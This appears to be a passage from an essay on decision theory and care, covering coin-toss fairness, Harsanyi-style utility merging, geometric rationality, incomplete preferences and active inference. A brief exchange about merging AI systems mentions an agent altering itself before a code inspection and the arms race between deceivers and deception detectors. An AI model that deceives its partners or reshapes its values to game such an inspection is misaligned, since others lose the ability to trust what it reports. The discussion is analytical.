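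Bradley and Stefánsson consider another approach, giving up expected utility for the patients. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, a coin toss is worth 1.2 in total, and a doctor who adds up what is good for each patient will prefer it to choosing one of them outright. But if the patients dislike risk, and the same chance is worth only 0.4 to each, the doctor should choose one of them without a toss. Fairness then depends on the patients' attitudes to risk, which seems wrong. Bradley and Stefánsson find that most theories of this kind do not easily support Diamond's judgement. They prefer a theory in which people and planners can value chances for their own sake.

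### Alice, Bob and the cake

Richard Ngo worries that merging people's interests into one utility function loses something, and his clearest example is about dividing cake. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, so each values the tenth cake as much as the first. They want to form a single agent that will divide ten cakes between them, and by Harsanyi's theorem it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If one of them has a higher weight, that person gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and anyone who offered the merged agent a crumb could persuade it to take all of Bob's cakes and give them to Alice.

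Ngo adds that the merged agent can't prefer a coin toss to both of the results it might produce. One commenter disagreed, giving the example of someone whose utility is the square of their money. That person would rather toss a coin for $2 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 2, than have $1, which has a utility of 1. Ngo replied that the possible results are $2 and $0, and that the person would rather have $2 than the toss. He is right, because the expected utility of a toss is the average of its two results' utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

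As with the parents' hours of sleep, the problem mostly disappears if each extra cake is worth less than the last. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights give them five cakes each, for a total utility of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if one person gets all ten. So the case depends on linear utilities, or on goods that people can't divide.

Another commenter argued that agents with truly linear utilities shouldn't mind an unequal split. Suppose the ingredients will make 12 cakes if all the cakes go to whichever of Alice and Bob is easier to bake for, but only 10 if the two must share equally. Each is equally likely to be the easier one. Before they find out who it is, each expects 6 cakes from the unequal arrangement and 5 from sharing, so both should agree to the unequal one, although one of them will get nothing. Readers who dislike this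 result may be imagining people who value a tenth cake less than the first, and whose utilities are therefore not linear.

A more general reply concerns the Pareto frontier, which is the set of plans where neither person can gain unless the other loses. Alice and Bob should want a plan on the frontier, since otherwise both could do better. Plot each plan as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. They can toss a weighted coin to choose between two plans, so any point on the straight line between two available points is also available. It follows that for every point on the frontier, there is a pair of weights for which no other plan has a higher weighted sum of their utilities. Where the frontier curves, they can merge into a utility maximiser with those weights and get the plan they want. Where it is straight, as with the cakes, many plans tie, but they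 can toss a weighted coin once to decide which of two utility maximisers to become.

Ngo doesn't dispute the geometry, but he argues that Alice and Bob usually can't carry out such a merger, because each has to rely on what the other says and does. If the weights are equal and Alice claims that each cake is worth twice as much to her as it really is, she gets all ten. If they toss a coin instead, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement and has a strong incentive to break it. Ngo compares this to a marriage in which each spouse handles some decisions. The spouses will sometimes work against each other, which isn't Pareto optimal. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while taking full account of the other's utility, but few people trust their spouse enough to agree to that.

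A commenter suggested that AI systems could solve the problem by jointly building a successor, each checking the successor's code, and then handing over everything they own. Ngo replied that this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, not if it were a neural network that nobody could interpret. Even with an explicit function, Alice might change herself before the inspection so that she really would be furious without cake. The commenter thought each side could check the other's history to learn what it originally wanted. Ngo doubted this, because systems that are better at detecting deception will also face better deceivers.

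These are good reasons for bargainers not to agree to maximise a weighted sum, and Ngo concludes that they should look for procedures that reward honesty. But someone who already cares about both Alice and Bob isn't bargaining with either of them. A mother who divides cakes between her children has no deal to break, and often knows what they like. Her only difficulty is that maximising the weighted sum doesn't require her to share the cakes between them.

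### Multiplying expected utilities

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agency, proposes a rule that does favour sharing, as part of what he calls geometric rationality. First work out each person's expected utility from a plan, then multiply the results:

score of a plan = (expected utility for Alice) × (expected utility for Bob)

If their claims are unequal, we raise each factor to a power that represents the person's weight. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* builds the rule from Nash bargaining, which multiplies together each person's gain over having no agreement.

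Suppose there is one cake, which they can't cut, and each person has a utility of 2 with it and 1 without it.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob gets the cake | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Coin that favours Alice 3 to 1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.19 |

The fair coin has the highest product, so the agent prefers it to giving the cake to either person for certain. This violates independence. Mixing each option with a 50% chance that Alice gets the cake turns the fair coin into the coin that favours Alice, and "Bob gets the cake" into the fair coin, so the agent's preference between the two reverses. This is sensible for someone who wants both people to have an equal chance, because if Alice already has half a chance, Bob should get the other half.

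The order of the two steps matters. If we multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then averaged over outcomes, every row of the table would score 2, because in every outcome one person has the cake and the other doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the logarithms of people's *expected* utilities. This sum isn't an average over outcomes and still favours the coin, so taking logarithms doesn't turn the agent back into an expected utility maximiser, contrary to what *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests.

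Multiplying people's expected utilities has two advantages as a model of care for several people. Nobody has to decide how many units of Alice's utility equal one unit of Bob's, because doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every score and leaves the ranking the same. The rule also gives more weight to gains for people with poor prospects. If one child's expected utility is 2 and the other's is 10, giving the first child an extra unit raises the product from 20 to 30, while giving it to the second raises the product only to 22.

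However, the rule needs a zero point for each person's utility, and its results depend heavily on which one is chosen. Suppose tossing the coin carries some risk of dropping the cake, in which case nobody gets it. With the numbers in the table, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent for the sake of fairness. If each person had a utility of 10 without the cake and 11 with it, the agent would accept only about 2.4 per cent. If each had a utility of 0 without the cake, the product would be zero whenever one of them was certain to miss out. Unlike anyone who cared about Alice and Bob, the agent would then be indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and throwing it away, and would prefer a toss with a 99 per cent risk of dropping the cake to either.

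Nash bargaining measures each person's gain from what they would get without an agreement. This baseline is natural for bargainers, but it gives them a reason to lie. If neither Alice nor Bob could get any of the ten cakes alone, the rule gives them five each. If Alice falsely claims that she could get eight without Bob, the rule maximises (*x* − 8)(10 − *x*), where *x* is her share, and gives her nine. The baseline is an odd choice for a carer even when everyone is honest. Without an agreement, a baby would get almost nothing and its parents would sleep well, and it isn't clear why a parent should measure everyone's good from there.

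Epstein and Segal derived a similar rule from axioms, replacing independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that when the group is indifferent between two lotteries but some members disagree about which is better, the group prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one. The second is that when the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which gets a one-third chance and which gets two thirds, and the same holds for any other split. Together with standard conditions, these imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities.

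The product of two people's utilities is quadratic, but the product of three people's isn't. Suppose one plan gives three children utilities of 4, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 2 and 2. The product is 4 for both plans. If we choose between the plans at random, with a two-thirds chance of the first and otherwise the second, the product of the children's expected utilities is about 5.3. With a one-third chance of the first, it is about 5.6. Epstein and Segal would call this difference a bias, since the children's competing claims were supposed to balance. So even people who agree that independence is wrong for groups don't have to accept Garrabrant's replacement.

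### After the coin has landed

According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the usual objection to independence is that it rules out some seemingly rational preferences, mostly about gambles people take for themselves. Defenders of independence reply that anyone who violates it will make a plan and then want to abandon it. The economist Mark Machina discussed this charge in 1989 using the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she agrees and he loses again, he can repeat the argument. The mother answers that he has had his chance.

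Her answer is consistent if she judges each choice as part of the whole plan. Before the toss, each child had a one-half chance of getting the treat. If she tosses again only when her daughter wins, her daughter's overall chance is a quarter and her son's is three quarters. With a utility of 2 for a child who gets the treat and 1 for a child who doesn't, the product of the children's expected utilities falls from 2.25 to about 2.19. If she tossed again whoever won, the chances would stay equal, but nothing would improve.

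Epstein and Segal generalise this into a rule that, once some of the uncertainty is resolved, the group should rank the remaining options as it would have ranked complete plans containing them. In their example, two people have one indivisible "unit of health", such as a cure that both need, and two units of money to share between them. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the cure and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects (12 + 2) / 2 = 7, for a product of 49.

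Once someone has won the cure, a group that looked only at the present would switch from dividing the money equally, which gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, to giving both units to the loser, which gives 10 × 3 = 30. A group that follows Epstein and Segal's rule also counts what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. If it gave all the money to the loser only after this result, the winner's expected value would be (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and the loser's would be (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5. The product would be 45, less than the 7 × 7 = 49 from equal money, so the group keeps to its plan.

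Garrabrant applies the same idea to a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job he badly wants in California. We can give them the following utilities.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| California | 2 | 12 | 24 |

If California weren't a possibility, they would choose Boston. Since it is, they have to plan for Bob not getting the job. Planning on Atlanta in that case gives Alice an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 and Bob 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, for a product of 28. Planning on Boston gives them 2 and 11, for a product of 22. They choose Atlanta because Bob already has such a good chance of getting what he wants. If the job fell through and someone then offered to let them switch to Boston for a small fee, they would refuse,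 so nobody can exploit them this way.

One commenter suggested letting the couple's joint utility function depend on whether the job offer arrived, which is Broome's reply again. Another proposed that Bob compensate Alice if they went to Boston, so that both would be better off than under the original plan. Garrabrant said he had chosen a large decision to rule this out. A third objected that the couple has a joint decision rule, not preferences, so its violation of independence shows nothing about rational preference. That may be right about couples, but Machina's mother is one person with preferences about two others, and she violates independence too.

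Consistency makes the right choice depend on things that can no longer happen. Two mothers might have the same treat, and children with the same needs, and rightly do different things because only one of them has already tossed a coin. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this needn't be irrational. If the mother values a fair chance for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to, keeping to her plan serves her well by her own standards, contrary to the usual charge that people like her end up badly off by theirs.

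Epstein and Segal discuss another of Harsanyi's objections. If chance makes a distribution fair, he asked in 1975, why is an official lottery fairer than the lottery of genes and upbringing that everyone has already been through? He imagined a policy of reallocating genes at random, and thought few people would find it morally better than leaving genes as they are. Epstein and Segal agree, because if everyone had an equal chance before birth, the lottery has already been held and the group shouldn't repeat it. They admit that their theory doesn't specify when to start counting people's chances. The mother therefore has to decide whether last week's toss matters today, or whether it matters that her daughter has always been luckier.

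Counting from the distant past can also produce unkind results. In Garrabrant's example, Bob loses the job he wanted and then, because he might have got it, loses the city he wanted as well. Someone who cared about him would probably feel he was now due some consolation. The person who doesn't get the cure is in a similar position, since he is ill and the group still won't give him the extra money. A fair chance matters to people when others decide between them, but it doesn't feed or cure the person who loses. A carer who considered only people's prospects before the coin landed would miss much of what they need afterwards.

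### Ranking options only when everyone's interests agree

Another way to keep people's interests separate is to avoid weighing them against each other. A mother could prefer one plan to another only when it is better for at least one of her two children and worse for neither. She would prefer giving Alice six cakes and Bob four to giving Alice five and Bob four. But she would not rank giving Alice six and Bob four against giving each child five, so her preferences would be incomplete.

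We can represent such preferences by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent prefers *X* to *Y* when

*X*'s expected utility is at least as high as *Y*'s on every function in the set and higher on at least one.

Here the set contains one function for Alice and one for Bob. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes using a set of functions as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences. The set can be larger if the children themselves have trouble ranking options. Eric Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's problem to groups whose members have incomplete preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) derives rules for such groups that respect some kinds of unanimity earlier rules could miss.

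Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If the mother were indifferent between Alice getting the only cake and Bob getting it, adding a cherry to Alice's cake would decide the matter. If her preferences are incomplete, the cherry doesn't decide it, because Bob would still lose the cake. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that even Leonard Savage, who founded much of modern decision theory, had difficulty separating the two. People have often defended completeness by saying that, in the end, people make choices. But if the mother chooses Alice because the bus is coming and someone has to have the cake, her choice doesn't show that she thinks it better for Alice to have it.

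An agent of this kind satisfies independence, because each function in its set does. This model therefore doesn't answer Diamond's objection. A coin toss is better for Bob and worse for Alice than giving Alice the cake for certain, so the mother prefers neither option. She may toss a coin, but she has no more reason to do so than to pick a child herself.

### The missing cherry

The standard argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose the mother has decided to give Alice a cake with a cherry on it. Someone offers to let her give Bob a plain cake instead. She has no preference between these options, so she may accept. The same person then offers to let her give the plain cake to Alice instead. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again. Alice now gets a plain cake, which is worse for her and no better for Bob than the cake with the cherry, which the mother could have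 given Alice by refusing both offers.

This argument is weaker than the money pump against someone with circular preferences. That person prefers making each trade to refusing it, whereas the mother could refuse at either step. She only needs a policy of refusing at the right time.

One such policy is to accept only improvements, as the person choosing between writing and law did. It is safe, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the starting point. If Alice had the cake by accident, Bob could never get it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the less restrictive policy of never settling for an option worse than one you have turned down. The mother can give the cake to Bob, but if she turned down giving Alice the cake with the cherry to do so, she then refuses to give Alice the plain cake. Sami Petersen formalized a rule of this kind and proved that it protects an agent that can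 foresee the possible trades.

Johan Gustafsson, who has written at length on money pumps, thinks the mother's preferences are defective if they permit her to lose the cherry, even if they don't require it. He also rejects policies like Thornley's, because he thinks that what it is rational to do now can't depend on options that are no longer available. When the second offer comes, the mother can give a plain cake to either Bob or Alice, and on his view it makes no difference that a cherry was available earlier.

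The same principle would require Machina's mother to toss the coin again. So people who drop completeness and people who drop independence need to give the same reply, that the past can matter. This is easy to accept in personal relationships. A father who promised his son the front seat yesterday has a reason to give it to him today, even if both children would enjoy it equally. Gustafsson could answer that breaking a promise is part of the outcome, and that nothing comparable is at stake with the cherry. But rather than valuing the past, Thornley's policy only requires the mother to remember that she could have had something better for Alice. A carer who never does this will waste things the people she cares for could have used.

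### Gambles in which someone must lose

In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument about agents made up of subagents that can each veto a change. They argued that these subagents would often benefit from agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, which would make the whole agent behave more like an ordinary utility maximiser.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each veto any offer, and they expect many offers. In half of them, Alice would gain 4 units of utility and Bob would lose 2. In the other half, Bob would gain 4 and Alice would lose 2. If they consider each offer separately, one of them always vetoes it and they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept every offer, each gains an average of one unit per offer. Both prefer the agreement, and under it they act like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum,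 reached without assuming completeness.

The agreement is attractive when there are many offers, since the gains and losses will probably even out. With only one offer, somebody will end up worse off, and Ngo's worry about the loser of a coin toss applies. Alice and Bob also need to predict roughly which offers they will get. If they agree to accept everything and then all the offers favour Alice, Bob will wish he had kept his veto.

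Even if everyone keeps their word, the single offer remains puzzling because the mother can prefer a gamble to doing nothing without preferring either of its results to doing nothing. If she decides for both children and a coin toss determines which child gains 4 and which loses 2, each child's expected gain is half of 4 minus half of 2, or 1, so she prefers the gamble. But if she knew which child would gain and which would lose, she would have no preference between that result and doing nothing.

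*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes a principle to rule this out. Under "negative dominance", someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The paper shows that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence. So a person who gives up completeness because she won't trade one child's good for the other's may also have to give up independence or negative dominance.

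It isn't obvious that she should accept the principle, though. If she asked the children beforehand, both would want her to take the gamble, and families often make such decisions. A move to a new town may turn out badly for one child and well for the other, and parents who refused every such risk would deprive both of good opportunities. But a loss of 2 might stand for something that no parent should impose on one child for the other's benefit, such as a serious injury. Expected utilities distinguish such a loss from a missed holiday only by its size.

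### How much to leave unranked

The strict version of this approach, with a separate function for each person and no weighing between them, leaves too much unranked to be a good model of care. Suppose Alice has broken her arm, and Bob would have to miss the end of a film while their mother took her to hospital. Going is better for Alice but worse for Bob, so under this version the mother has no preference. The strict version also describes sacrifice poorly, because a parent who included a function for her own interests would never prefer getting up for the baby to staying in bed, which is better for her.

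The set can instead contain several weighted sums, with weights that vary within limits. Suppose the mother thinks that neither child's good counts for more than twice the other's, but has no more exact view. She prefers any change that gives one child more than twice what the other loses. Alice's arm easily meets this condition. If one child gains 3 and the other loses 2, some of the weighted sums rise and others fall, so she has no preference. A set with only one pair of weights gives Harsanyi's agent, and wider limits leave more pairs of options unranked.

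The parent who wakes at two in the morning could use such a set too. Suppose she counts the baby's good as worth between one and two times her own, and she loses 4 units of her own good by getting up. If getting up is worth more than 4 units to the baby, every weighting favours it, and she prefers to go. If it is worth less than 2, she prefers to stay in bed. In between she has no preference, and may go or stay. This allows for the real latitude a loving parent can have about how much to give up, which a single utility function can represent only as an exact tie. But the axioms don't set the limits on the weighting, and they give no reason why she should count the baby's good at least as much as her own.

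## Active inference as a model of a single agent

Expected utility theory uses probabilities to describe what the parent who wakes at two in the morning believes, and utilities to describe what she wants. Active inference uses probabilities for both, treating her goals as strong expectations. Supporters of active inference, led by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, hold that it covers everything expected utility theory does and also explains curiosity. It can also model a parent whose goal is that her baby is fed, but under the standard formula she then makes some strange choices.

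### Perception as revising beliefs

Active inference grew out of the view that the brain predicts its own sensory input. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasts this with an older view, in which the eyes send data inward and the brain gradually builds an abstract description from it. In the newer view, the brain constantly runs a model of the world, predicts the signal from each receptor, and passes only the errors inward. Kulveit thinks most neuroscientists now accept this. The further claim that the same mechanism produces action is more controversial.

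A generative model gives the probability of each hidden state of the world and the probability of each observation in each state. Suppose again that the parent gives hunger a probability of 0.6 and fussing 0.4. She also thinks a hungry baby would cry loudly with probability 0.8, and a fussing one with probability 0.3. Then she hears a loud cry. To revise her belief, she looks for the new probabilities *q* that minimise a quantity called variational free energy:

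*F* = complexity − accuracy

complexity = sum over states of *q*(state) × ln(*q*(state) / *p*(state))

accuracy = sum over states of *q*(state) × ln *p*(cry given state)

Here *p*(state) is what she believed before the cry. Complexity measures how much her new belief differs from the old one, and accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for what she heard.

| New probability of hunger | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
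|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 0 | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.42 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.22 | 0.73 |

The best answer is 0.8, which matches Bayes' theorem. She could have used the theorem directly because there are only two states, but the exact calculation becomes impractical with thousands of states. An agent can instead search a manageable set of beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy.

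The minimum, 0.51, is the negative logarithm of 0.6, the overall probability she gave to hearing a loud cry. Information theorists call this the cry's "surprise", though she need not feel surprised.

### Action and the preference prior

The parent can't bring the free energy of that cry below 0.51 by changing her beliefs, but she can change what she hears next. Kulveit gives the example of a man who predicts that he will soon be holding a cup of tea. Since he isn't holding one, he can either stop expecting the tea or make the prediction true by picking up the cup.

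For this to produce action, the agent has to keep some predictions despite contrary evidence. Someone whose body temperature drops, for example, keeps expecting to be warm and acts to make that true. Kulveit says the early literature called such expectations "fixed priors", a name he considers unfortunate. In models of planning, this role is played by the preference prior, a probability distribution that describes how the agent would like things to turn out.

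Since a planner hasn't yet observed the future, it scores each plan by its expected free energy and prefers the lowest score:

*G*(plan) = risk + ambiguity

risk = sum over states of *q*(state) × ln(*q*(state) / *c*(state))

ambiguity = sum over states of *q*(state) × *H*(observations in that state)

Now *q* is the probability of each state if the agent follows the plan, and *c* is its probability under the preference prior. Risk is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. *H* is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the observations are when the state is known. If a baby in a dark room is silent half the time and whimpers half the time, whether it is hungry or asleep, each state has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If turning on the light means that a hungry baby always looks hungry and a sleeping baby always looks asleep, the entropy with the light on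 is zero.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* uses the ambiguity term to explain why people who lose their keys at night look first under the streetlight. There, they can tell by looking whether the keys are there or not.

Perception therefore minimises variational free energy, while planning minimises expected free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes these as two separate minimisations.

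### Fed nine times in ten

In this example, an agent wants to be fed and will always know whether it has been, so ambiguity is zero. Its preference prior gives "I am fed" a probability of 0.9 and "I am not fed" 0.1. The table compares three plans. The last column shows the expected logarithm of the preference prior, which an expected utility maximiser would maximise if log probability were its utility.

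| Chance of being fed | Risk | Expected log prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | −0.655 |

The utility maximiser picks the plan that is certain to feed it, but the active inference agent picks the one that feeds it nine times in ten, because those odds exactly match its preference prior. It would even choose a three-in-four chance of a meal over a certain one.

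The two agents differ because risk equals the expected surprise of the outcome minus the entropy of the outcome. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes this entropy term as keeping options open. That description fits an agent that can later choose among the states it might reach, but not an agent with a one-in-ten chance of missing dinner, because it can't decide whether that happens.

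These preferences also violate independence. The nine-in-ten plan is a gamble between being fed, with a risk of 0.105, and not being fed, with a risk of 2.3. The agent prefers this gamble to the certainty of either outcome, which an expected utility maximiser never does.

### What follows for care

The numbers stay the same if we replace "I am fed" with "she is fed", where "she" is the agent's baby. Nothing in the mathematics requires the preference prior to describe the agent's own condition, so active inference can represent a goal that concerns someone else as easily as expected utility theory can. But given a choice between a plan that is certain to feed the baby and an equally easy one that leaves her hungry one time in ten, this parent chooses the second, which nobody who cared about the baby would do.

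In some cases the same feature looks attractive. Suppose the preference prior of Machina's mother gives each child a probability of 0.5 of getting the treat. Tossing a fair coin has a risk of zero, while simply giving the treat to either child has a risk of 0.69, so she tosses the coin. But if her prior gave her daughter a probability of 0.7, she would look for a coin that favoured her daughter seven to three. She is matching the distribution in her prior, so her choice is fair only if that distribution is fair.

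It also matters whether the preference prior covers states or observations. A parent whose preferred observation is a quiet baby monitor can get it by feeding the baby or by unplugging the monitor. Unplugging the monitor would not satisfy a parent whose preferred state is a fed baby, because the baby would still be hungry.

The ambiguity term can distort care too. Suppose a father assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to his son being happy, and has no preference about where the boy spends the summer. At camp the boy would be happy with probability 0.9, but his letters home would be equally likely to sound cheerful or gloomy whatever he felt. At home he would be happy with probability 0.5, but his father could always tell how he felt. Camp has a risk of zero and an ambiguity of 0.69, while home has a risk of 0.51 and no ambiguity. Home has the lower total, so the father keeps his son there,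 even though the boy is more likely to be happy at camp.

### Sharpening the preferences

A defender can reply that these agents want the wrong thing, and that a parent who really cares would give "she is fed" a probability much closer to 1. With that change, the results for the same two plans are as follows.

| Preference prior for "fed" | Risk if fed for certain | Risk if fed nine times in ten |
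|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.145 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 |

The agent switches to the certain plan once the preference prior is above about 0.963. The father also changes his mind if his preference prior gives a probability of 0.999 to his son being happy, in which case camp scores about 1.1 and home about 2.8.

Da Costa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They build the preference prior from a reward *R* for each state, making each state's preferred probability proportional to exp(β*R*), so that a higher β means a sharper preference. When there is no ambiguity, the score of a plan is then

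*G* = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of outcomes) + constant

As β grows, the expected reward outweighs the entropy. In the limit, the agent chooses a plan with the highest expected reward and uses entropy only to break ties.

This removes the difference between the two theories, but it also makes the preference prior less like a prediction. A parent, for example, may expect her baby to be fed on nine nights in ten but want it fed every night.

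### Is expected utility a special case?

In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues described expected utility theory, which economists use to model choice, as a special case of minimising free energy. Da Costa and colleagues later gave the most careful argument for this claim, a proof that holds only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the agent plans only one step ahead. When it plans further, standard active inference can miss the best plan even if the agent's preferences are perfectly sharp, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a parent has half a bottle by her bed, which will satisfy the baby with probability 0.6. In the kitchen she will find either milk to warm or formula to mix, with equal probability, and either would satisfy the baby. The best plan is to go to the kitchen and use whichever she finds, which always works. But the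 standard agent scores "go to the kitchen and warm the milk" and "go to the kitchen and mix the formula" separately, and each works only half the time, so it chooses the half bottle.

Da Costa and colleagues show that a newer version of active inference, called sophisticated inference, solves this problem. It works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever situation it reaches. An agent with sharp preferences then chooses what an expected reward maximiser would, however many steps there are.

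Kuhn calls the claim that active inference includes expected utility the "subsumption thesis", and argues against the comparisons its supporters have used. Two of these involve a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward of 1, the other holds a penalty of 1, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which is which. The agent has two moves. In one version, it can't leave an arm once it enters. Kuhn shows that an expected utility maximiser would visit the cue first in this version, although supporters had claimed it would see no point in doing so. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue first guarantees a reward of 1.

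In the other version, an agent that guesses wrong can correct its mistake, so guessing yields a total of either 2 or 0, while checking the cue first yields 1. An agent that values rewards in proportion to their size is indifferent between the two, but one that values the second unit less than the first will check the cue. Supporters of active inference had counted this caution as an advantage of their theory, but economists have long modelled it by letting utility rise more slowly than reward.

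Someone who maximises expected utility will seek information whenever it is likely to lead to better choices, as the daughter did when she asked her father about the ready meals. In active inference, information can make a plan more attractive even if it will never affect a later choice.

In Kuhn's other example, a paraglider chooses which of two mountains to climb. He has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of the first, which is one kilometre high, and a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 kilometres high. If he fails, he ends up in a chasm. Both climbs have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres, and they have the same entropy because each splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4. An active inference agent whose preference prior depends directly on height is therefore indifferent between them, whereas a utility maximiser climbs the smaller mountain if cautious and the larger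 if bold.

Supporters can easily reply by building the preference prior from the paraglider's utility for height instead of the height itself. If his utility is the square root of the height, the smaller mountain is worth 0.6 to him and the larger about 0.49, so he climbs the smaller one. Kuhn objects that letting each agent have its own utility function conflicts with the idea that active inference derives behaviour from physics. That objection seems too strict, since the theory already allows agents to have different preference priors. But if active inference can reproduce a cautious climber only by taking his utility function as an input, then it includes expected utility theory partly because it already uses a component of that theory.

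### A bridge through limited deliberation

Kuhn also shows how to get from expected utility to active inference by assuming that thinking is costly. In a theory called information-theoretic bounded rationality, an agent starts with default probabilities *p* for the outcomes and deliberates its way to better ones, *q*. It maximises

expected utility under *q* − (1/β) × sum over outcomes of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

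The second term penalizes the deliberation needed to move away from the default, and a higher β makes this penalty smaller. The best *q* gives each outcome a probability proportional to *p* × exp(β*U*), where *U* is the outcome's utility.

Suppose a parent would feed the baby half the time by default, feeding it is worth 1, and β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The best compromise is then to feed it with probability 0.9. So the preference prior in the "fed" example could describe a tired parent for whom more reliability isn't worth the effort.

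Kuhn then takes this compromise as the agent's goal. When the agent can see the state of the world, minimising the distance from the goal is exactly the same as minimising expected free energy. However, the interpretation fails if someone offers the parent a plan that is certain to work and takes no extra effort. She settled for a nine-in-ten chance because greater reliability took more effort, but an agent that treats the compromise as its goal will still reject the certain plan.

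The two theories also differ when the agent can't see the state directly. The bounded agent's score is then expected free energy without the ambiguity term. A bounded father with the same preferences would send his son to camp, because he doesn't mind that the letters are hard to interpret.

### Where expected free energy comes from

Much of active inference's appeal comes from the claim that curiosity follows from a single principle, that living things minimise free energy. The argument is that they must therefore plan by minimising the free energy they expect in future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this way of planning doesn't follow from the principle.

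In perception, the agent tries to explain its observations while changing its beliefs as little as possible, so complexity, which measures that change, counts against a belief. Applied to future observations, the same formula counts against plans that would change the agent's beliefs. A parent who followed it would avoid checking on her baby, because what she saw might change her beliefs. Expected free energy gives this term the opposite sign, so learning counts in a plan's favour. Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting the expected information gain from their formula for future observations gives expected free energy, and on their account the agent is curious only because the formula includes that term.

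One proposal starts from the idea that an agent should minimise the difference between the future it predicts and the future it wants, counting both states and observations. Kuhn's bridge leads to the same quantity. This starting point doesn't rule out that rewarding information is useful.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, reports that researchers now recognise that variational and expected free energy are very different. The paper examines whether four formulas used in the literature for expected free energy can all follow from one definition. All four follow from a definition that uses preferences over observations, although two give only an upper bound on expected free energy. But nobody has rigorously justified that definition. A definition that uses preferences over hidden states has a justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it.

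They also show that preferences over observations and over states can conflict. Suppose a fed baby is quiet with probability 0.6 and a hungry one with probability 0.4, and a parent wants quiet with probability 0.8. To find the matching preference about feeding, we have to solve

0.6 × *c*(fed) + 0.4 × *c*(hungry) = 0.8

with the two probabilities adding to 1. The only solution is 2 for "fed" and −1 for "hungry", which aren't probabilities. Even a baby that is always fed will be quiet only 60 per cent of the time. So a parent can't always translate a wish about what she hears into a wish about how the baby is.

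*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) replies by deriving the theory from physics and showing that all four formulas agree in systems with almost no random noise, where observations reveal the state exactly. Such systems have no ambiguity to minimise, but the paper keeps the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will look for situations where observations make the state clear. Champion and colleagues accept that the formulas agree in noise-free systems, but the general case, which includes a parent listening to a baby through a wall, remains open. This doesn't stop programs based on the theory from working, but it weakens the claim that any agent *must* behave this way.

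### Where the preferences come from

Another objection is that the modeller has to supply the goals, since nothing in the basic theory would lead a system to eat, for example. Kulveit acknowledges that without such an addition, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable.

He suggests that evolution supplied a few preferences. Simple animals had chemical systems for controlling things such as temperature and hunger long before they had large brains. Evolution could have connected a general-purpose predictor to these systems without encoding every useful goal in the genes. The other preferences come from learning. Someone who has to stay warm learns that they usually wear a jacket on cold days, and this expectation leads them to pick up the jacket on the way out. People end up with different goals mainly because they have had different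 experiences.

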